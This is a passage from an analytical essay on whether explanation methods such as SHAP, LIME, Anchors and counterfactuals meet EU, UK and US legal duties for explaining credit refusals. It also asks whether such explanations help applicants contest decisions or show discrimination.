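Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn these legal duties into a ranking of explanation methods. They chose ten methods that featured in at least 10 of 30 survey papers. A legal expert on the team translated each provision of the AI Act into technical properties. For Article 86, the expert decided that an explanation must:

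- include only features that influenced the output, and omit none that did;
- stay stable when the case hardly changes, and to some extent resist manipulation;
- be short.

The researchers then scored every method from 1 to 5 on each property. They started with estimates from ChatGPT, checked these against the literature, and changed all of them. The final scores are therefore the researchers' own judgements, though ChatGPT's estimates may still have influenced them.

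Properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The score for a category is

category score = sum of (*λ* × points/5) / sum of *λ*

where *λ* is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for an optional one and 0.5 for one that the law partly requires. The overall score is the average of the three categories. Anchors, for instance, get 1 point for stability, which is mandatory, and 3 for resisting manipulation, which is partly required. Their robustness score is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.33.

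The table applies the formula to the methods discussed earlier. DiCE is the program for generating counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first and LIME last among the nine methods that qualify for Article 86. Second place is barely ahead of third, which DiCE shares with two other methods.

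SHAP's lead depends on generous marks. It gets full marks for faithfulness and 4 out of 5 for stability. Yet in Hwang and colleagues' experiments the top feature could change from one run to the next, and Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP a poor guide to the effect of small changes. Sovrano and colleagues say that their marks for faithfulness assume exact SHAP values. If we take one point off each of SHAP's two faithfulness marks and two points off its stability mark, its overall score falls to 0.64 and it drops from first place to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't test changes to the marks.

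The scale also inflates the scores of weak methods. A method with none of the required properties gets 1 point for each, so it scores 0.2 instead of zero. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these methods and don't prove legal compliance. Their translation of the law into properties is probably the most useful part of their work, since a lender could use it as a checklist whichever method it chose.

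### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it, replacing Article 22 with provisions that allow most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. An organisation must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, all the act's data protection provisions are now in force.

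The right to ask about the logic involved remains, and *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR still uphold a right to explanation. Because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment came after Brexit, British courts can take it into account but aren't bound by it. A British lender therefore has less certainty about how much detail it must give.

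The ICO's more technical guidance, *Annexe 3*, reviews the main methods one by one and treats them as supplements to a broader explanation. It describes surrogate models as good for diagnosing and improving a model, but warns that they often miss complicated relationships between features. It also warns that LIME is sensitive to how closeness is measured and that SHAP assumes features are independent. Because the choice of counterfactuals can seem arbitrary, it recommends combining them with other methods.

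The ICO does not prohibit surrogates. It suggests using *R*², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, to measure how well they fit. This would identify a surrogate that fits badly, but a high *R*² wouldn't show that a letter to a customer gives the right reasons for a decision.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks the whole approach is misdirected and argues that technical explanations can amount to a "regulatory fiction", which he defines as "a formal compliance with transparency requirements that lacks substantive effect". A bank can send a customer a list of weights and claim to have complied, even if the customer learns nothing they can use. He cites studies in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools, and research suggesting that banks use explanations mainly to improve their models. These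 studies support the claim that such tools suit developers better than customers, but they don't measure how borrowers respond to a well-written letter.

Górski proposes "justifiable AI" in place of technical explanation. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge, for example, has to give reasons based on the facts and the law. Polish judges who rely on an expert can't just say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have a similar obligation. In his view, the bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. Under guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, firms are already expected to do some of this by explaining why the data they use are relevant.

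*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to keep the right to explanation and, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), asks the EU for guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and connect them to enforcement and redress.

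Górski is right that a lender should have to defend its rule as well as describe it, as Bovens's definition of accountability also requires. But a justification without a technical explanation may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone because of their postcode, and the letter argues carefully that high debt is risky. Even if the argument is sound, the letter would fail the Dun & Bradstreet test, because debt was not the principle the lender actually applied. Someone with access to the model could find this out by entering a lower debt, running the model again and getting another refusal.

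## Do these methods supply the reasons US credit law requires?

A US lender that refuses an applicant credit must give them a list of reasons, but it doesn't have to explain how its model works. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required this list, called an adverse action notice, since Congress amended the act in 1976. The duty applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision, so the European disputes over what counts as an automated decision don't arise.

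### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the act, and its official interpretations supply the details. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the main ones:

- The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just tell applicants that they missed its minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards.
- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender.
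- A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any principal reason.

The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if applicants won't see what it has to do with repayment. But the lender "need not describe how or why" the factor counted against them. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy report from a US research nonprofit, the lender needn't even say whether the factor was too high or too low. Regulators also discourage listing more than four or five reasons.

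A notice to our applicant could therefore read "Income; amount of existing debt". It wouldn't have to mention the limits of 40 and 5, or that meeting either one would have been enough. The same notice would probably fail the Dun & Bradstreet test in Europe, because it doesn't explain how the lender used the data.

This makes an explanation method's task much easier, because it only has to pick out the right few factors, not imitate the model throughout a neighbourhood or get the size of every coefficient right. But if it picks wrongly, the notice is false. In the narrow version of the loan example, LIME gave income a weight of zero, so a notice based on it would leave out a principal reason. Conditional SHAP can cause the opposite error, leading the lender to name a factor that its system didn't score.

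Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes and teach them about their finances. FinRegLab points out that these aims can conflict. A precise description of the feature that led to a refusal is best for spotting a wrong entry in a credit file, but a simpler, broader one may be more useful to someone who wants to improve their chances with many lenders.

### The withdrawn circular

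The CFPB concluded in its circular that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm is too complicated for anyone to identify them. A lender can't use its failure to understand its own method as a defence, and it can't lawfully use a model if it is unable to give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions.

The circular's first endnote deals with tools such as LIME and SHAP. It says that post hoc explanations "approximate models", that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. It doesn't explain how to validate an explanation or how accurate one has to be. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against misusing the sample reasons printed in Regulation B.

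The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which writes for lawyers who represent consumers, notes that the bureau objected to the burden of guidance in general and didn't criticise the content of any particular document. The withdrawal left the act, Regulation B and the official interpretations unchanged. Courts can still adopt a withdrawn document's reasoning if they find it persuasive.

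The accuracy rule comes from the official interpretations, so it still applies. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that they must validate a post hoc method before relying on it. This may make little difference to a careful lender, since it's hard to know that a reason is accurate without checking. The bigger change is probably in enforcement, because the bureau also said it was reducing its enforcement work and largely leaving enforcement to others.

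### A test of seven vendors' tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested on real credit files whether the available tools find the right reasons. It is the updated version of the Stanford and FinRegLab study that Zest AI cited in defence of its methods. Zest AI was one of seven vendors that took part, along with Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI and Stratyfy. The researchers also tested their own versions of open-source tools, including LIME and SHAP. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, Flourish Ventures and JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, funded the project.

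The data came from a national credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012, and trained four models to predict serious card delinquency or bankruptcy within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex ones, a gradient boosting model and a larger neural network, used 652. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simple models scored 0.82 and 0.80, and the complex ones 0.87 and 0.86.

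For the test of adverse action notices, the researchers drew 3,000 applicants for whom the gradient boosting model predicted a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name four features behind each refusal. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests of fidelity:

- They looked for the applicant whose values on the four named features were most similar. If the model approved this person, something other than the four features must have mattered.
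- They changed the four features, moving numerical ones by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour where the data allowed, and ran the model again.

Four tools, three from vendors and one open-source, picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that added most to the predicted risk. The table compares them with the three tools based on LIME and with features chosen at random. A good tool scores low in the columns for similar applicants and high in the columns for refusals reversed.

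| Choice of features | Similar applicants approved (complex models) | Refusals reversed (complex models) | Similar applicants approved (logistic regression) | Refusals reversed (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance for the complex models, while the four SHAP tools did much better. For the logistic regression, LIME reversed more refusals than SHAP did. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME fits a linear formula, which suits a model that is close to linear.

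Some of SHAP's lead may come from how the features were ranked rather than from Shapley values. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk, and did worse. For one of them, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants. This is expected, because ranking by absolute size can list a feature that strongly helped an applicant as a reason for refusing them. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked this way, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the method from the effect of the ranking. A lender could make the same ranking mistake with either method.

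The test with similar applicants also favors the tools more than it appears to. People with the same record of late payments tend to be alike in many other ways, so the model may refuse both for reasons that aren't on the list. The second test changes only the named features, which makes it closer to the legal question of which factors the lender scored. In that test, changing the features named by the best tools lowered the complex models' predicted risk by about 4 percentage points on average. This was a larger reduction than changing random or closely correlated features produced in every comparison, which is good evidence that the named features mattered. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that they were the four that mattered most.

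### Did the tools agree?

The same applicant could receive quite different notices from different tools. For the complex models, any two tools shared an average of 0.74 features out of four. Two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared 1.79, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. Agreement was higher for the logistic regression, where two of these SHAP tools shared 2.38.

Credit files contain many near-duplicate features, so two tools may name different features that mean much the same to an applicant. Blattner and colleagues therefore sorted the features into 14 subjects, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, compared the tools again, and concluded that much of the disagreement among the best tools disappears. That conclusion seems generous for adverse action notices, since the overlap for the complex models rose only from 1.79 to 2.25 out of four. Sorting the features into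 four types of product, such as mortgages and credit cards, raised the overlap to 3.10, but a notice that gave only "credit card" as a reason would hardly be specific.

Explanations agreed even less between models. When the good SHAP tools explained the same refusals under the gradient boosting model and the larger neural network, about 30% of the features matched. The two models may rely on different data, and the notice has to describe the model the lender used, so the low agreement isn't necessarily a fault.

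The study compared tools and models but not repeated runs of one tool. Hwang and colleagues later found that rerunning SHAP can change the top features, so some of the disagreement between vendors may be sampling noise.

### Principal reasons are poor advice

The researchers also tested whether the tools could find each refused applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year, which the law doesn't require. The tools did this reasonably well for the logistic regression. They suggested eight changes on average, which would have gotten 80% of applicants approved. For the gradient boosting model they suggested 62 changes, which worked for 36% of applicants, and for the larger neural network 137 changes, which worked for 27%.

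The most successful set of suggestions for the gradient boosting model reversed 98% of refusals but needed 235 changes per person. The least successful kept to four changes and reversed 7%. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. About a quarter of those for the gradient boosting model were larger than any 12-month change in the data. The sample included people at every level of predicted risk, so some applicants were so far from approval that they may have had no realistic path to it.

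For more than a third of the applicants refused by the gradient boosting model, the suggested path shared no features with the four reasons. A lender can therefore give accurate reasons that do little to help someone who wants a card next year. FinRegLab reports a growing debate about whether notices should include advice on how to qualify. The experiment suggests that adding it would require a separate calculation, and that four items would rarely be enough with a complex model.

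### The tools on racial disparities

The study also examined fair lending law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, as Blattner and colleagues described it in 2023, a lender's practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory practice couldn't reasonably meet. Lenders traditionally looked for the features that contributed most to a disparity and removed or altered them.

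The credit files didn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants, using

adverse impact ratio = minority approval rate / white approval rate

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and many firms treat 0.8 as a minimum. Each model's cut-off was set so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%. At those cut-offs, the ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.68 for the small neural network, 0.73 for gradient boosting and 0.81 for the larger neural network. These models hadn't gone through the fairness reviews that lenders carry out before using a model, so the figures don't show how real lenders perform.

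Each tool identified ten features behind the disparity. To check them, the researchers reweighted the data so that an identified feature had the same distribution in both groups. With gradient boosting, equalising one identified feature raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10. The tools that worked combined a feature's link to race with its importance to the model, and the choice of SHAP, LIME or another method to measure importance made little difference. Tools that ignored importance usually did worse than choosing features at random.

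However, when the researchers removed these features and retrained the complex models, accuracy fell and the disparity hardly shrank. Automated searches that built fairness into the training or compared many alternative models did much better. The original gradient boosting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants at a cut-off of 20% predicted risk. The fairest alternatives from three such searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and none of them lowered white approvals. They also approved more loans to people who later defaulted.

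This weakens one argument for post hoc explanations, that a lender must be able to explain a disparity before reducing it. Explanations may still help a compliance team notice a feature that would be embarrassing or legally impossible to defend.

### Which reason should our applicant get?

Earlier, SHAP gave debt, income or both as the reason for our applicant's refusal, depending on the approved person it compared them with.

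Regulators faced this problem long before SHAP existed. FinRegLab describes two comparisons that the official guidance accepts for scoring systems. A lender can compare the refused applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average of all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

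The two comparisons can disagree even for a simple scorecard. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history and 40 for income. If applicants who barely passed scored an average of 60 and 45, the applicant's largest shortfall is in payment history. But the largest shortfall is in income if the averages for all applicants are 50 and 70. Either ranking would follow the guidance, so US law allows the main reason to depend on the comparison, and it doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made.

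The guidance fits models that award separate points for each factor, which our lender's model doesn't do. Suppose half of the people it barely approved earn 40 and owe 9, and the other half earn 30 and owe 5. On average they earn 35 and owe 7, but the model would refuse someone with those figures, so comparing our applicant with this average makes no sense. SHAP instead compares the applicant with each of these people separately and then averages the results, which gives income and debt −0.5 each.

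The notice should name both income and debt, because changing either one would have reversed the refusal. A notice can list four reasons, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. A lender that compared our applicant only with the person who earns 28 and owes 3 would report debt alone, and I doubt it could defend this by blaming its software.

When a model uses hundreds of features, an explanation has to leave most of them out, and the reference group the applicant is compared with helps determine which. For Merrick and Taly's rejected borrower, income mattered only in the comparison with accepted applicants. A lender should therefore choose its reference group before it sees the results. People who were only just approved seem most sensible, because they show what the refused applicant lacked.

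The lender can also check its list directly by replacing each of the applicant's 652 values in turn with a typical value from the reference group and running the model each time. This takes 652 runs, compared with the 5,000 that LIME uses by default, and would show whether any unlisted feature has a larger effect than the listed ones. It can't prove that the list is complete, because it would miss features that matter only in combination. But any lender with access to its own model can validate its lists this way, at least for a sample of refusals.

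### Turning attributions into reason codes

Lenders normally translate feature names into reason codes for applicants. These are standard phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" from the sample list in Regulation B. Lenders don't have to use the list, and a lender that picks the closest phrase when none matches the real reason violates the regulation.

FinRegLab distinguishes two types of reason code. Model-based codes come from the factors that raised the applicant's predicted risk. Strategic codes come from fixed rules outside the model, such as refusing anyone with a past bankruptcy. The notice must include any factor that led to an automatic refusal. SHAP and LIME can't detect these rules if the lender runs them only on the model, so a notice based entirely on their output could omit the actual reason.

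Some lenders refuse everyone below a certain credit score, and they usually copy the reason codes that the score's supplier provides. This is risky because, although a separate law on credit reports requires a list of the key factors behind a credit score, that list doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal under the official interpretations.

For model-based codes, the order of the steps matters. Suppose the SHAP values that raised an applicant's risk are:

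| Feature | SHAP value | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.06 | Credit use |
| Mortgage payments 30 days late | 0.03 | Late mortgage payments |
| Mortgage payments 60 days late | 0.03 | Late mortgage payments |
| Mortgage payments 90 days late | 0.03 | Late mortgage payments |

If the lender ranks the features first and then translates them into reason codes, the main reason is credit use. If it first adds up the values for each code, the main reason is late mortgage payments, with a total of 0.09. Adding first seems better, because ranking first can miss a problem that the model splits across many features. Shapley values make this easy because they are designed to add up. But the lender chooses which features go in each group, and a broad group can also hide a reason if some of its features helped the applicant and cancel out the others.

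The study couldn't test the translation of features into codes, because the credit bureau required the researchers to conceal what some features were and few of the vendors offered translation. Its results therefore apply only to the raw lists of features, and a notice based on an accurate list can still be misleading.

### Letting a language model write the notice

A lender could give the SHAP values to a language model and have it write the letter. ECOA's requirements don't change with the technology, so the lender is responsible for every reason in the text. The safest arrangement is for the lender to select the reasons first and use the language model only to rephrase them. Ordinary software can then check that the letter contains those reasons and no others.

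A language model used to write the applicant's letter may well explain how or why a factor counted, for example by adding that high balances often lead to missed payments. The law doesn't require such an explanation, and a list of SHAP values doesn't support it. The letter would be friendlier, but it would include a claim the lender had never checked.

The risk is greater when the language model also made the credit decision and the lender asks it to explain the decision. Gemma's answer about the debt-to-income ratio conflicted with its SHAP values but would look normal in an adverse action notice, so the lender would have to test such a reason on the model before using it.

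## Can a refused applicant use one to overturn the decision or prove discrimination?

Accurate reasons for a refusal don't show that the refusal was wrong. An applicant needs evidence against the decision to get it reversed, and people often expect an explanation to supply that evidence. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of policy submissions on challenging algorithmic decisions, found that the submissions treat an explanation as a necessary step before a challenge. Wachter and colleagues don't think the GDPR makes an explanation a precondition for contesting a decision, but they expect counterfactuals to help, because these show which facts the outcome depended on.

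In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued that an explanation can help people challenge a decision when they combine it with their own intuitions about how such decisions ought to be made. For example, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, an applicant can object that the model has the relationship backwards.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive coefficient. The tree was 68% accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, so the counterfactual and the LIME explanation both pointed to a real fault in a poor model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove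 that even such evidence wouldn't show that the refusal was wrong.

### What counts as a wrong refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards and leave aside whether those standards are fair. They do this because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender that has departed from its own rules has a reason to back down.

Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off *τ*. Three decisions can then come apart:

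- With perfect foresight, the lender would approve everyone who will in fact repay.
- With perfect statistics, it would approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true chance that someone with the data *x* repays.
- In practice, it approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is whatever the lender has on file.

The table ranks what an applicant might establish, from the strongest claim to the weakest.

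| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal was wrong in fact | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| The refusal was wrong on the data | The applicant's true chance of repaying is above the cut-off | Errors in the file; disagreement among equally good models |
| A decision nearby is wrong | The model misjudges someone with similar data | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
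| An estimate nearby is wrong | The model's probability is off for someone with similar data | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two claims are grounds for reversing the refusal. The bottom two could be true even if the lender treated this applicant correctly, because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere.

### An error somewhere nearby

Intuitively, very similar people should get the same decision. If this holds for a refused applicant and their counterfactual, whom the model would approve, then the model must be wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell which.

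Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with a single feature that runs from 0 to 1. The true chance of repayment equals the feature, so someone at 0.2 has a 20% chance of repaying. The lender's cut-off is 50%. The model's estimate is twice the feature up to 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Feature | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
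|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (applicant) | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 (counterfactual) | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant is right that the two cases are almost identical and should get the same decision, and the explanation has uncovered an error. But the error was approving the other case, so correcting it would still leave the applicant without a loan.

The intuition is also weaker than it looks, because any lender with a cut-off treats some nearly identical applicants differently, and a counterfactual search looks for those pairs. The example lender approves our applicant at a debt of 5 and refuses them at 5.1. It could reply that the line has to fall somewhere, and that a small difference sometimes matters for good reason. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two loan applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally sign the contract.

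We can check a LIME explanation against the intuition that a feature should push the estimate in a certain direction. If a higher income should never reduce the chance of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient, then the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. This follows only if LIME's formula fits well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variation its income term produces. Even if the estimates are wrong, the decisions may all be right. In the same one-feature example, the model's estimate falls as the feature increases from 0.5 to 0.7, when it should rise, but it stays above 50%, so the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

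An anchor can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are sufficient for approval. Suppose everyone with large savings should get a loan, but an anchor with a precision of 0.96 shows that the model refuses people who want to borrow for more than 31 months. The model then approves about 4% of the altered cases with such long loans. If more than 4% of those cases also have large savings, the model must be wrongly refusing some of them. The applicant may not have large savings, however. An applicant who does has a much stronger case, but it rests on the rule about savings, and the anchor adds nothing to it.

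These theorems set a high standard because they concern what an explanation can prove. When the intuition about two similar people is sound, the applicant has still learned that the lender either wrongly refused them or wrongly approved someone almost the same, which seems worth investigating. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw the missing distinction between evidence that justifies a review and evidence that justifies a reversal. A conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition can reasonably justify a review, but it would be a mistake for a lender to treat it as enough for a reversal, or for an applicant to expect that.

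### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

The simplest ground for reversing a refusal is wrong data. In the earlier example of a file that shows a debt of 8 instead of 4, correcting the entry turns the refusal into an approval. The lender could resist only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would undermine its other decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues list several ways such errors arise, including duplicate entries in a credit history and court records of another person with the same name.

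Explanations do not reliably reveal these errors. The applicant would spot the mistake on reading "You would have been approved with a debt of 5", because they already owe less than that. If the lender instead sent the equally true statement "You would have been approved with an income of 40", the applicant would learn nothing about the debt. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong, and conclude that the lender should simply show people their data and ask them to confirm it.

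An applicant can also challenge the choice of model. Training depends on many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity. If the lender has no good reason to prefer its model to the others, it has no good reason to prefer that model's result for this applicant.

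Suppose ten such models assess the applicant and four of them approve. Freiesleben and colleagues would then calculate

estimated bound = the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

Six of the ten models refuse this applicant and four approve. Only one of those decisions is right on the data, so at least 40% of the models are wrong about this applicant.

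The bound is the chance that a model drawn at random from the lender's training process gets this applicant wrong, before anyone knows what that model decides. It does not mean that the refusal had a 40% chance of being wrong. If nine of the ten models approved, the applicant's case would be much better, but the bound would fall to 0.1 because the models would mostly agree. The share of models that approve is probably more useful to someone who wants to overturn a refusal.

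The bound also requires several assumptions:

- The lender draws the models at random from the same training process, without regard to this applicant's data.
- All of them perform well enough that the lender could have chosen any of them.
- The applicant's data are correct.

Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. If four of ten approve, the share among all the models the lender might have trained could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Small samples also tend to understate the bound. If half of all such models would approve the applicant, the average estimate of the bound from samples of ten would be 0.38 instead of 0.5.

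Applicants can't run this test themselves, because it requires the lender's training data. Lenders may object to the cost of building and vetting ten models instead of one. The right response when the models disagree is also unclear. If their estimates are all close to the cut-off, the applicant is an ordinary borderline case, but estimates that are far apart suggest that the training data contain little about similar people. Approving every applicant the models disagree on would abandon the lender's cut-off, so having a person review these cases seems more sensible.

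Lastly, an applicant can point to facts the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student who answers an accusation of cheating by producing handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Our applicant might show that they have paid rent equal to the loan instalments for six years. The model's decision may have been right given only income and debt, but the lender now has more information.

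An explanation is more helpful here because it shows the applicant which point to answer. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue because of a vegan diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. A counterfactual that mentions the diet gives Yaojun something specific to rebut, though Yaojun has to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to see that it is useful.

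Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the lender estimates every probability perfectly. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals count equally in the proof, so it holds for a cut-off of 50% but not in general. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and a group of applicants has a 92% chance. The lender approves them all, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 95% and 89%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 47% of its decisions are wrong.

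The result holds if each wrong approval counts as much as nine wrong refusals, the trade-off a 90% cut-off implies. The extra evidence then helps the lender. It doesn't necessarily help applicants as a group, though each applicant can choose whether to submit it.

In practice, a lender has no model that can process a rent history it has never seen, so the lender and the applicant have to negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should be most willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or uncertain about the applicant. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence.

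### Letting applicants question the model

A lender that provides only one counterfactual chooses which one. Huang and Grote argue that this matters more for a challenge than for recourse, because in a challenge the lender and the applicant have opposing interests. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs counterfactuals about things they can change, such as their debt, while one who suspects discrimination needs them about fixed characteristics such as race. Software that searches for practical advice normally excludes those characteristics, so it usually won't produce a counterfactual that helps show discrimination.

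The closest counterfactual may not be the relevant one either. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. By the software's measure of distance, the extra year may be the smaller change. They argue that Kenji should still be able to base a challenge on the counterfactual about race, since an employer is not allowed to consider race, however small its effect. Giving him only the main reason for his rejection would therefore not be enough.

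Combinations of traits add to the difficulty. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling out this kind of discrimination means testing every combination of changes. Two traits with two possible values each require three tests, and ten such traits require 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own inputs on the model. Our applicant could enter a debt of 4, then an income of 42, and see the result each time. This prevents the lender from selecting convenient counterfactuals and lets the applicant use facts that only they know.

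The number of questions is limited partly because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Methods for protecting privacy work only with such a limit. People who know how the model works can also adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote note that those already well off are usually best placed to do so.

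Applicants who can ask only a few questions have to choose them well, and many won't know where to start. Huang and Grote compare such applicants to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it is relevant. A doctor can help by asking the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could do the same for applicants, and that lenders could publish a summary of the features the model relies on most, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Counterfactuals became popular partly because they take little computation and are easy to read, and much of that advantage disappears if an expert has to help with each one.

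### Why one explanation can't rule out discrimination

When a protected trait is one of the model's inputs, changing it and running the model again is a good test for discrimination. If the lender's model refuses a woman but approves an otherwise identical application from a man, she has strong evidence that the lender treated her worse because of her sex, which EU law calls direct discrimination.

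A counterfactual may still be incomplete evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. To build a case, Behm would need to know that a better test score would have led to an interview. But that counterfactual doesn't establish that the disorder caused the low score, or that it had no bearing on the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

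Most lenders leave protected traits out of their models, and the test then can't show whether a model discriminates. No counterfactual can mention the trait, and marginal SHAP gives it a value of zero even if the model relies on a proxy for it, such as lifting ability in the removal company example. Even when the trait is an input, it can have a real effect while its SHAP value is near zero, as the impossibility theorems showed.

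Suppose our lender starts refusing anyone who has worked part-time for more than two of the past five years, and this applies to 30% of female applicants and 5% of male ones. A woman refused for this reason can learn from an accurate explanation that part-time work was decisive. She may suspect that the rule affects women more, but the explanation would be the same if the percentages were reversed, because the counterfactual depends on the model and her own data, while the disparity also depends on who else applies.

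EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the firm can't justify it. A local explanation doesn't provide the figures about other people that the applicant needs to show the disadvantage. It also doesn't provide the evidence the lender needs to defend the rule, which must show that part-time work predicts default and that the lender has no less harmful way of assessing the risk.

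Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether the results of post hoc methods could meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They concluded that the methods are often useful but can't guarantee the insights they produce, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure a model's decisions are fair. They also considered the law poorly suited to algorithmic decisions.

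As Huang and Grote point out, a person who would have been accepted as a member of another group has grounds for a complaint, but this doesn't show that the model disadvantages the whole group. Equal approval rates also don't show that the model treated every individual properly, so a lender can't answer one applicant's complaint by citing group averages.

### Comparing explanations between groups

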